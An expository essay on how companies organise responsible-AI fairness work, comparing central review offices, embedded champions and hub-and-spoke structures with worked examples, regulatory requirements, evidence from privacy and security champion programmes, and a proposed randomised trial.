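Central reviewers often learn of changes late. If the central office reviews the screening tool once a year, a change made at a random time will wait six months on average for its next review. With the 10-point gap from the earlier example, the tool would wrongly turn away about 20 additional qualified people from group B for one type of job in that time. Reviewing every change would be impractical, because if 30 teams each update their product once a fortnight, the office would have 780 updates to review a year, or three every working day.

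Automatic monitoring is faster, but somebody has to deal with the alarms. If each of the 30 products needs 20 comparisons, the office has 600 results to review in every round. Even if every product is fair, about 30 of these will be false alarms at the usual 5% level. Testing a second sample for each alarm would reduce the number to one or two, but arranging 30 new samples takes people who know where to find the data and whom to ask. Champions can do this for their own products.

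The central office also knows little about each product, so its rules can be hard to apply. A former member of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team recalled colleagues reading the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and saying, "I don't know how this applies".

#### The team that Microsoft closed

That recollection comes from Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which broke the news of the layoffs in March 2023. At its largest, in 2020, the Ethics and Society team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. They showed product teams how to apply the company's principles and wrote rules where none existed. They also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, that helped designers imagine the harm a product might do.

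In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. In March 2023 it laid off the remaining members as part of 10,000 job cuts, but kept the Office of Responsible AI.

Microsoft presented this as moving the work closer to the products. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team in 2022 that the "central hub" was handing over its abilities and responsibilities to the product teams. He also said the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers. A Microsoft spokesperson later told Meyer (*Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, 2023) that over six years the company had increased the number of people in product teams dedicated to upholding its AI principles, and had expanded the Office of Responsible AI. If so, Microsoft was partly replacing a central team with embedded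 specialists.

The employees complained that the company had lost the people who translated general rules into decisions about particular designs. One said the closure left a gap in how Microsoft designed AI products as a whole. These accounts come from people who were losing their jobs or their colleagues, and nobody published measurements showing whether the products became less fair.

Microsoft already had champions at the time, and one of their duties was to help teams apply the prescribed practices. If many teams still couldn't see how the principles applied, the champions were either not helping enough or relying on the specialists to help. In either case, a company would be unwise to expect champions, who have other full-time jobs, to replace a team of specialists.

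Having the team had not guaranteed that Microsoft would act on its advice. In 2022 its members warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could closely imitate living artists, and they suggested blocking prompts that named those artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking those prompts. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns.

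Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft's arrangements were "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the centre. Microsoft still had both the central office and the champions in 2026, which counts somewhat against her prediction. But offices and roles can remain long after the work has become superficial, and Microsoft's publications don't show whether that has happened.

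### Combining the two

The idea of dividing the work between the centre and product teams predates most champion programmes. Rakova and colleagues heard about it in interviews in late 2019. In most of the organisations they covered, nobody was clearly accountable for responsible AI. In a few, several teams shared accountability throughout a product's life, a review board oversaw the work, and some people had responsible AI roles within or across product groups.

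Rakova and colleagues called these practices "emerging" and did not test whether they worked. People working inside product teams often had to express their results as clicks, new users or lost customers, even when those measures didn't fit. One interviewee imagined a separate operations role to make sure that assessments continued after release, which would make the monitoring proposed for champions part of someone's formal job.

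Corporate privacy offers an earlier model, which is essentially a hub and spoke. Rakova and colleagues cite research by Bamberger and Mulligan, who recommended having a privacy professional who works across the company and building expertise within each business unit.

#### Adding fairness to an existing review

Fairness staff have also found ways to use a central function that wasn't set up for them. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, interviewed or held workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. One data scientist had written fairness checklists, which the company rejected several times. But every product team already had to answer ten privacy questions before launching an AI feature, so the data scientist and a teammate allied with the privacy team and added some fairness questions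 to the same form.

They no longer had to persuade anyone to fill in a checklist, because nobody could launch without completing the form. More people from other teams then said they wanted to work on fairness. A product manager at another large company used the same approach, adding "little things" to the existing privacy practice. Because engineers "just don't like low scores", this manager also had models scored from 1 to 10, with a low score for any without a fairness analysis or an explanation of how they worked.

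A champion on the screening team could copy this, but a form teams complete before launch does not cover later changes. Some colleagues in the study thought of fairness as a task they could finish. When a designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already found the answer at the last one. For monitoring, the champion should add her questions to something that recurs, such as the checklist engineers complete for every update.

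The tactic also requires a strong existing review that teams can add questions to. Everyone who described using privacy procedures this way worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees, and a start-up may have no such procedure. Both the data scientist and the product manager hoped to have a separate fairness assessment eventually. All the participants had already worked on fairness, and the researchers didn't measure whether the extra questions changed any product.

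### Three arrangements compared

No published study seems to compare companies that have only a central function, only champions, or a hub-and-spoke structure. The comparison here is therefore an inference from evidence about each part.

The difference in cost is smaller than it might appear. If 30 champions each spend a fifth of their time on the role, the company pays for the equivalent of six full-time people. Six central staff could each look after five products and give every product the same one day a week. A hub and spoke with three central staff and 30 champions who each spend a tenth of their time on the role also costs six salaries. But each champion then has only about 17 hours a month, and comparing recommendation rates before and after six updates would take 12 of them.

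Staff turnover affects champions and central teams differently. Suppose each champion has a 15% chance of leaving the role in any year. A company with 30 champions will lose four or five in a typical year, and its chance of keeping all of them is below 1%. If replacing a champion takes three months, then on average about one team has no champion at any time. A central team can cover for one absent member more easily, but a company can abolish the whole team with a single decision, as Microsoft did.

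| | Central function only | Champions only | Hub and spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to learn of changes | Quick to notice changes, slower when the champion needs outside help | Quick to notice; slow to act if the centre must approve everything |
| Consistency | High | Low, because each champion chooses her own measures | High for shared measures, with room for extra ones |
| Independence | Staff don't report to the product manager, but do work for the company | Low | The champion measures and the centre recalculates |
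| Cost for 30 products | Six full-time staff, in this example | The same, plus the cost of 30 people building similar tools | The same, plus time for coordination |
| Staff changes | Survives one departure; one round of cuts can end it | Frequent small gaps, with nobody to fill them | The centre can cover for a champion and train her successor |

For a company with many products, the hub-and-spoke model looks best. Microsoft's *Design a system for AI governance* also recommends a hybrid, though that is roughly the structure Microsoft itself has. The main danger is that the champion and the central office each assume the other is monitoring the product. A company with two products probably doesn't need a hub. It could have a champion for each product and ask them to check each other's figures.

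#### Who does what after an alarm

To avoid that confusion, the company can name one person or team to lead each step. For the screening tool, it might divide the work like this:

| Step | Who leads | Who checks or helps |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the gap | Champion, with the central team's tool | A central analyst receives the same figures |
| Confirm it on a fresh sample | Champion | Recruiters read the applications; the analyst recalculates the gap |
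| Trace the cause | Champion | An engineer tests the suspected fault; the central team looks for it in other products |
| Decide what to do | Product manager, using the agreed threshold | A company lawyer advises; a senior manager signs any decision to wait |
| Make the fix | An engineer | Champion compares recommendation rates before release |
| Escalate a missed deadline | Central office | Champion can also escalate at any time |
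| Inform customers and, where necessary, regulators | Central office | Champion supplies the facts |
| Measure again and close the case | Central analyst | Champion organises the new sample |

The champion leads the steps that depend on knowing the product. Escalation is normally one of her duties too, but the central office takes the lead when a deadline is missed. If the team records each confirmed gap in a shared log with a date for starting the fix, the office can write to the senior manager as soon as that date passes, so the champion doesn't have to complain about her own colleagues. She would still need to escalate anything that doesn't appear in the log, such as a product manager who keeps asking for one more sample.

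### The three lines

Banks and other large companies often divide the management of risk into three "lines". The Institute of Internal Auditors published a revised version of this model in 2020. In the first line, the people who make and run a product manage its risks. In the second, specialists advise them and monitor and challenge their work. In the third, internal auditors check whether the other two lines are doing their jobs, and they answer to the board instead of to management.

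A champion belongs to the first line because she helps to build the product. The central function is the second line. A company that describes its champions as second-line is claiming an independence they don't have. But a champion who reviews other teams' products, as some of Microsoft's do, is doing second-line work on those products. The 2020 model allows a company to blend the first two lines, but a champion still shouldn't be the only check on a tool she works on.

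An auditor in the third line could take ten old alarms from the log and check how many led to a second sample, a dated decision and a repair. She could also check whether the central office wrote to the senior manager on time, which the central office is unlikely to report about itself. She wouldn't need to calculate any fairness gaps for either check.

Adding more lines doesn't necessarily make an organisation safer. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013, after the financial crisis, that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security and had blurred responsibilities. It also found that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue. Responsibility can diffuse between departments, as it can between colleagues, when each line assumes that another has dealt with a problem.

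### What laws and standards require

None of the main laws and standards requires a company to have champions in its product teams, though the EU's AI Act, the US government's risk framework and the international standard for managing AI all call for some form of monitoring and for people to have defined responsibilities.

| | Who it applies to | Monitoring | Roles and skills | Position in December 2026 |
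|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Companies that provide or use them | Providers collect and analyse performance data; users monitor operation and report risks | Providers set out staff responsibilities; users assign competent people to oversee the system | Main duties start on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools |
| EU AI Act: AI literacy | Companies that provide or use any AI system | None | Support staff in learning about AI | In force |
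| NIST framework | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Plan for monitoring after release | Document roles and train staff | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Monitor systems in operation | Assign responsibilities and ensure competence | Voluntary; outside auditors can certify compliance |

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The company that makes the screening tool is its provider, and a shop that uses it to choose staff is a deployer. The Act treats tools that filter job applications as high-risk.

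Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people are the closest the Act comes to a named owner, but they work for the deployer, not in the team that builds the system.

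Most of this isn't binding yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 17 and 26. For systems used in employment, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The start date for Article 72 is less clear because the article is outside the postponed chapter. Digital Policy Alert lists the article's monitoring duty as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products, which don't include hiring tools. The rules that make a hiring tool high-risk, and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check, are both in the postponed chapter. The duty therefore probably has little practical effect on the screening tool before December 2027, though a company should confirm this with a lawyer. The text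 in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which leaves companies only three months to use them.

The new rules also mostly exempt a high-risk system that is already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) The screening team might make such a change in an update without anyone realizing that it has legal consequences. A champion who keeps a log of changes could help the company's lawyers spot it, though the Act doesn't require a champion.

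Another amendment, already in force, helps with missing group data. Providers and deployers may, in exceptional cases, use sensitive information such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict and record access, delete the data afterwards, and not pass it to other parties. That last condition seems to stop a shop from sending applicants' answers on an ethnicity form to the tool's maker. The access restrictions are also a reason to give the data to a small central team rather than to 30 champions who each hold a copy.

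The AI literacy duty has applied since February 2025, and the law firm Reed Smith gives 2 August 2026 as the start of formal enforcement. Lawmakers softened the duty before that date, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The lawmakers explain in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that a strict duty didn't suit every company and was an extra burden, particularly for smaller ones. Training champions could count towards this duty, but so could a general course for all staff.

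These laws may influence companies before they take effect. In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues recommend using the prospect of regulation to encourage companies to build their capacity for responsible AI. They also want regulators to put real accountability ahead of following procedures. A company that lists a champion in every team but has no record of anything the champions changed would be following procedures without showing real accountability.

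#### NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. "Govern" includes documenting who is responsible for what, training staff, and having executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. "Measure" includes evaluating fairness, and "manage" includes plans for monitoring a system after release. Microsoft says it aligns its own work with the four functions.

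The framework also calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. A champion who helps build the screening tool wouldn't qualify, so she could prepare the figures, but somebody else would need to examine them.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets out how to manage AI across an organisation. Senior management must assign and communicate responsibilities, and the organisation must run internal audits with objective auditors. An annex lists controls, including a way for staff to report concerns and the monitoring of systems in use. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so. Adopting the standard is voluntary, although a customer may require a certificate before buying. A company could be certified with a central team monitoring every product and no champions.

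## Whether champions improve fairness: the evidence

No major law or standard requires champions, so a company that appoints them presumably expects them to make its products fairer. Research has not yet established whether they do. Most of it records what people in companies say about their work. The quantitative studies of champions come from computer security, and they count good practices rather than harm avoided.

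### What would count as success

Suppose a company appoints a champion in each of its 30 product teams. A year later, it reports that all 30 champions have finished their training and run 360 monthly checks in total. These figures measure only activity, and would be the same if every champion had just glanced at the dashboard once a month.

The company wants to know whether champions find problems sooner, whether gaps between groups close, and whether fewer people are harmed as a result. All three outcomes are harder to measure than they seem.

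The number of problems found is ambiguous evidence of whether champions improve fairness. If teams found four fairness gaps in the year before they had champions and 12 in the year after, the champions may have uncovered gaps that already existed, or the products may have become less fair. Calculating the share of problems that champions find requires knowing how many exist.

A gap can also close because a tool gets worse for one group. In the earlier example, the screening tool recommended 80% of qualified people in group A and 70% in group B. If the team lowered group A's rate to 70%, the gap would be zero, but the tool would turn away another 200 qualified people from group A and help nobody in group B.

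Finding a problem sooner helps only if someone fixes it sooner. Group B lost about 20 recommendations in six months because of that gap. A champion who noticed it after one month could have prevented about 17 of those losses, provided the engineers repaired the tool at once. If the repair had to wait for next year's release, the early warning would have prevented none.

Activity is much easier to report than results, but a company that reports only activity may not notice decoupling, a gap between what its policy says and what its staff do. Deng and colleagues point to research by Edelman on how companies expanded their human resources departments in response to anti-discrimination law. The new procedures could become detached from real reform, yet courts still treated procedures of this kind as evidence of diligence. The same could happen to a champions programme. The review also found that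 good documentation of how models perform now counts towards some practitioners' performance targets. This encourages people to write documentation, but even excellent documentation may not change the product.

### What 161 studies measured

The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues is the best place to look for evidence about outcomes because it covers so much of the field. They searched for peer-reviewed studies, published from 2018 to August 2025, of how people in industry practise responsible AI, and found two from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

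| Method | Papers | People per study, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Observing and questioning people as they work | 3 | Not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Not given |

Some papers used more than one method. Interviews can help explain why a fairness check didn't happen, but they are a poor way to learn whether a product treats people better than it did last year, because the person being interviewed may not know.

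Even the studies that track change over time mostly measure opinions. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and in the later interviews they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. In a 2024 survey by Oldfield and colleagues, a larger share of respondents saw fairness as an important concern than in a survey by Holstein and colleagues several years earlier. Both results are encouraging, but neither shows that any product became fairer.

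Deng and colleagues report no study that measured whether champions make products fairer. The closest other research doesn't answer the question either. Smith and colleagues surveyed product staff but didn't ask about named owners, and Srinivasan and colleagues assigned a named owner in teams of AI agents rather than people.

This doesn't prove that no such study exists. The reviewers included only papers that had collected evidence from people in industry, such as through interviews or surveys. Their search would have missed a purely statistical comparison of products with and without champions, as well as any company's unpublished figures. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, though, so they were well placed to hear of research on the best-known champions programme.

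#### Low priority

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in both the earliest studies and those from 2025. It is about as well established as any finding in this field, although the figure counts papers that mention the problem, not companies that have it.

If nobody on a product team has time for fairness, a champion with protected hours might make a big difference. But companies that neglect fairness are also the most likely to take those hours back.

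#### Where the evidence comes from

Most participants worked in Western countries, though the review's numbers are inconsistent. It counts 130 papers with participants from the United States in one place, about 80% of the total, but elsewhere gives shares of 38% for the United States and 14% for the United Kingdom. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia.

Much of a champion's job is persuasion, which may be harder in some workplaces than others. Several studies of Asian practitioners found that many with technical training were enthusiastic about progress and played down responsible AI, often because their employers put innovation first. A champion who does well in Germany, where a tradition of works councils has made ethical discussion more normal, might fail to persuade anyone in such a company. Most of the studies also predate the spread of generative AI or don't focus on it.

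Deng and colleagues think the field has catalogued enough problems and should start building remedies and testing them in real companies. They also want researchers to study how remedies work together. A trial of champions who lack both time and someone to escalate to could easily show no effect, even if champions with both would have succeeded.

### Privacy champions

Until someone runs such a trial, the most relevant evidence comes from champions for other causes. Privacy champions seem a close match, since they also protect users who rarely see what a product does with their data.

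In *Privacy Champions in Software Teams*, Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021) interviewed 12 people whom others had nominated for promoting users' privacy. Eleven of them described indifference or hostility from colleagues or users, and nine described conflicts with other priorities, such as deadlines and cost. One woman said that colleagues sometimes overlooked her in meetings, so she sent her opinions to her director, who raised them for her.

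The interviewees thought they learned and taught most when privacy came up in reviews of an actual design. They considered this more useful than company-wide awareness programmes or training for new staff. Tahaei and colleagues conclude that privacy champions can be effective if managers and enough other developers support them.

That may well be right, but it rests on the champions' own accounts. Nobody counted privacy faults in their products or compared those products with ones from teams that had no champion. Recruiting by nomination also favours success, because someone who tried and gave up is unlikely to be nominated. Eight of the 12 had an official title or role related to privacy or security, which makes them closer to embedded specialists than to engineers with a small extra duty.

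Later work has added recommendations more than measurements. In *Embedding Privacy Into Design Through Software Developers*, Tahaei, Vaniea and Rashid (2022) draw on the same 12 interviews to advise companies to put privacy champions in their teams. The article also describes an experiment on advertising choices, not champions, in which 400 people with experience of developing mobile apps chose between personalised advertising and a version that collects less data about users. They were significantly more likely to choose the second when the wording of the choice emphasised the effect on privacy.

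There is experimental evidence for changing a few words on a settings page, but none for appointing a champion. That doesn't make the wording change more useful, since a champion can deal with problems that no settings page covers. But a company could try some cheaper remedies before appointing one.

For *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law*, Yao, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed 12 designers who argue for privacy at work. The designers' biggest difficulties came from colleagues with more power and resources, who might put business goals first. This fits what ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues, but this study also didn't measure what happened to users.

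Simply comparing companies with and without champions wouldn't settle whether champions improve fairness. For *Privacy Engineering in the Wild*, Iwaya, Babar and Rashid (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners from 29 companies and found that the climate at work strongly influenced how people handled privacy. Bosses who knew little about privacy, or gave it low priority, made things worse. A company whose leaders care about privacy will probably appoint champions and also take many other steps to protect its users, so if its products turn out better, the champions may have contributed little.

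### Security champions

Security champions have existed for longer, and here researchers have at least tried to keep score.

*Security Champions Without Support* (Gutfleisch, Schöps and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a test of appointing champions. In this case study, the researchers followed five software teams at a large e-commerce company after it appointed champions. They scored the teams' security practices with a standard questionnaire and held 15 interviews with champions and developers.

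The scores varied widely from team to team. The champions differed in their knowledge of security and commitment to the role, but they agreed that they lacked support from the company's security experts and managers. Gutfleisch and colleagues conclude that a company needs to do more than appoint individuals.

Five teams in one company are too few to show how much champions help, and there was no group of similar teams without champions for comparison. But the result counts against the simplest case for champions, which is that naming one is enough. If it were, the five teams should have ended up more alike.

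The questionnaire comes from OWASP, an organisation that publishes free guidance on software security. One of the questions is "Have you identified a Security Champion for each development team?", so a company can raise its score by appointing champions, even if they have not yet done anything.

Research on security champions has also focused on how to set up the role. *Establishing a Security Champion in Agile Software Teams* (2023), a systematic review, describes champions as important for improving security culture but notes that little is known about how to achieve this.

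#### The BSIMM surveys

Much larger numbers come from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a survey that has compared companies' security programmes since 2008. Assessors interview about 20 people at each company and give it credit for each security activity it carries out well enough.

Freeman (2023), in *BSIMM14*, reports that companies with a champions programme scored 25% higher on average than companies without one, and calls this a "measurable impact" of the decision to have champions. The survey's owner, then part of Synopsys and now called Black Duck, is a security business and not a neutral party, but the figure would be hard to interpret even if a neutral party had published it.

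Suppose champions have no effect. Half the companies have a large security budget and carry out an average of 50 activities, while the other half have a small budget and carry out an average of 32. Three-quarters of the companies with large budgets have champions, compared with a quarter of those with small budgets.

| | With champions | Without champions |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a large budget | 75% | 25% |
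| Average number of activities | 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 32 = 45.5 | 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 32 = 36.5 |

In this example, companies with champions score 25% higher only because of their budgets. The real companies may be quite different, and their champions may have had an effect, but we can't determine this from the published difference.

The comparison is also somewhat circular. *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, an analysis of earlier BSIMM data by Weir, Migues and Williams, lists creating a group of champions, training it and finding new members for it among the activities that count towards a company's score. If a company without champions has 40 activities, a 25% higher score means ten more, and up to three of those could be part of the champions programme itself.

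The analysis covers 322 assessments of 211 companies over 12 years. One of its authors, Migues, worked for Synopsys. The companies are mostly large and based in the Americas, and each needed a central security group to take part, so they are not typical. Even so, the median number of champions was zero. The top tenth of companies each had 78 or more.

Weir and colleagues also found that many companies created or abandoned their champions between assessments. Researchers could therefore use the same records to compare each company's score before and after it gained or lost its champions. This would be a fairer comparison because it would remove differences between companies that don't change over time, such as their industry. It would not remove the effect of other changes made at the same time, since a company that hires a new security chief may start a champions programme and improve everything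 else in the same year.

These scores measure companies' security activities, which limits what any analysis of them can show. Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) covers 130 companies, with about 7,500 champions and 97,000 applications, and records which of 126 activities each company carries out. It doesn't count the flaws in those applications or the people who lost data because of them, so a company could score well and still suffer a serious breach.

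### Where the comparison with security breaks down

Like fairness champions, security champions know less than the specialists, depend on support from people above them, and work in teams that want to launch. The finding that security champions without support achieve uneven results therefore probably applies to fairness champions too.

The biggest difference between security and fairness is that people rarely dispute whether a security hole is a fault, while a change that improves one measure of fairness can worsen another.

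Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for finance jobs through the screening tool. Half of the applicants in group A are qualified, but only a quarter of those in group B are, perhaps because fewer of them had the chance to study finance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people recommended | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |
| Unqualified people recommended | 100 of 500 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
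| Everyone recommended | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) |
| Recommended people who are qualified | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 350 (57%) |

A champion who looks only at the first two rows will call the tool fair, because it treats qualified people the same way in both groups, and does the same for unqualified people. But the selection-rate ratio in the third row is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule.

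The second champion could persuade the team to recommend 500 people from group B as well. But only 50 qualified people in group B are not already recommended, so at least 100 of the extra 150 would be unqualified. The tool would then recommend at least a third of the unqualified people in group B but still only a fifth of those in group A, so it would no longer be fair by the first champion's measures.

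Two champions could each do the arithmetic correctly and still report that the other had made fairness worse, which makes it hard to count champions' successes. Security has fewer such disputes and better measures. Five of the 12 privacy champions told Tahaei and colleagues that security was more widely valued than privacy or more mature, with clearer terms and measures. Eight said that privacy is hard to measure. One had tried and failed to settle how many people a group must contain before its members count as anonymous, much as fairness staff struggle to say what score is good enough.

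A security champion can also appeal to the company's self-interest more easily than a responsible AI champion can. A security breach usually hurts the company, which has to repair its systems and answer to its customers, while an unfair screening tool mostly hurts applicants, who may never find out that it was unfair.

These differences suggest that fairness champions would achieve less than security champions. But software teams already have scanners, outside testers and central experts looking for security holes, so a security champion only adds to existing checks. In a team where nobody has compared how the product treats different groups, the first person to do so may find a lot in a week. I don't think the evidence from security shows which effect is larger.

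### A trial that companies could run

Companies rarely appoint all their champions on the same day. A company that chose at random which teams got champions first could fairly compare those teams with the ones still waiting. Every team due a champion would still get one, and the random draw would cost almost nothing.

To get round the problem of not knowing how many faults exist, the experimenters would plant some. They would make a test copy of each product, run it on old or invented data, and send its figures to the team through the usual monitoring tools. Real applicants would never meet the test copy. A trial might go like this:

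1. Every team agrees to take part and learns that a fault may appear in its test copy during the year, but not when or what.
2. The organisers settle which fairness measure applies to each product, and what a team must report for a fault to count as found.
3. They draw lots. Half the teams get a trained champion now, and the other half get one a year later.
4. Three months on, someone outside the teams plants a fault. On the screening team, this could be a blanked field for overseas qualifications.
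5. A judge who doesn't know which teams have champions reads the reports and decides whether each team found its fault within 30 days.

Some of the test copies should contain no fault. Otherwise a champion who raised the alarm every month would get a perfect score. An experienced analyst should also try to find the faults in advance, because a small gap in a small group can take many months to show up, even when the champion is careful.

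A champion who spends a fifth of her week on the role gives her team about 35 hours a month that the waiting teams don't have. If her team finds more faults, the reason may be the extra hours rather than having a named champion. The organisers could control for this by giving the waiting teams the same hours and tools, to share out however they like. The trial would then test whether naming one person helps, which is the claim that the argument from diffused responsibility depends on.

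#### How many teams it would take

Suppose teams without champions find 40% of planted faults within 30 days, and the organisers want to be able to detect a rise to 70%. Both figures are guesses. The usual standard is 80% power, which means that if champions really make that much difference, the trial has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result. With one fault per team, the calculation is:

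> teams in each half = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ (0.70 − 0.40)² = 39

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 from 80% power. So the trial needs about 40 teams in each half, or 80 altogether. Few companies have that many teams building AI products.

Planting three faults in each test copy, at different times, would reduce the number, but not to a third. A team that finds one fault is more likely to find the next, so the organisers learn less from the second and third. The table assumes a moderate correlation of 0.3 between a team's results on different faults.

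| Rise in the share of faults found | One fault per team | Three faults per team |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 70% | About 40 teams in each half | About 21 |
| 40% to 55% | About 170 | About 90 |

A rise from 40% to 55% would still be worth having, but almost no company could detect it alone. A company with 30 teams would have about a 40% chance of detecting even a rise to 70% with one fault per team, and roughly a 65% chance with three, so finding no effect wouldn't show that champions don't work.

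Several companies could pool their teams, drawing lots separately within each company so that differences between employers don't distort the result. They would have to let an outsider see how often their teams miss faults, but companies already do something similar for security. For example, Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) compares the practices of 111 organisations.

Teams within a company also talk to each other. If a champion tells a friend on a team still waiting for its champion to check the overseas qualifications field, that team may find its fault too, and the trial will underestimate the effect of champions. Giving neighbouring teams the same start date would help, but the trial would need more teams.

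#### From planted faults to real ones

No launch depends on a test copy, so finding a fault in it does the product manager no harm. To learn whether champions also get faults fixed, the organisers would need to follow the real products for the rest of the year. A central analyst could measure the same gaps in every team, with or without a champion, and record how long each gap lasted and whether it closed because the worse-served group did better.

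Real gaps appear unpredictably, and some teams may have none, so this part of the trial would be less precise. It could still show whether champions help get problems fixed, which the planted faults can't. If teams with champions found 70% of the planted faults but left their real gaps open as long as teams without champions did, the company would know that its champions could find problems and that it should look next at who has the power to fix them.
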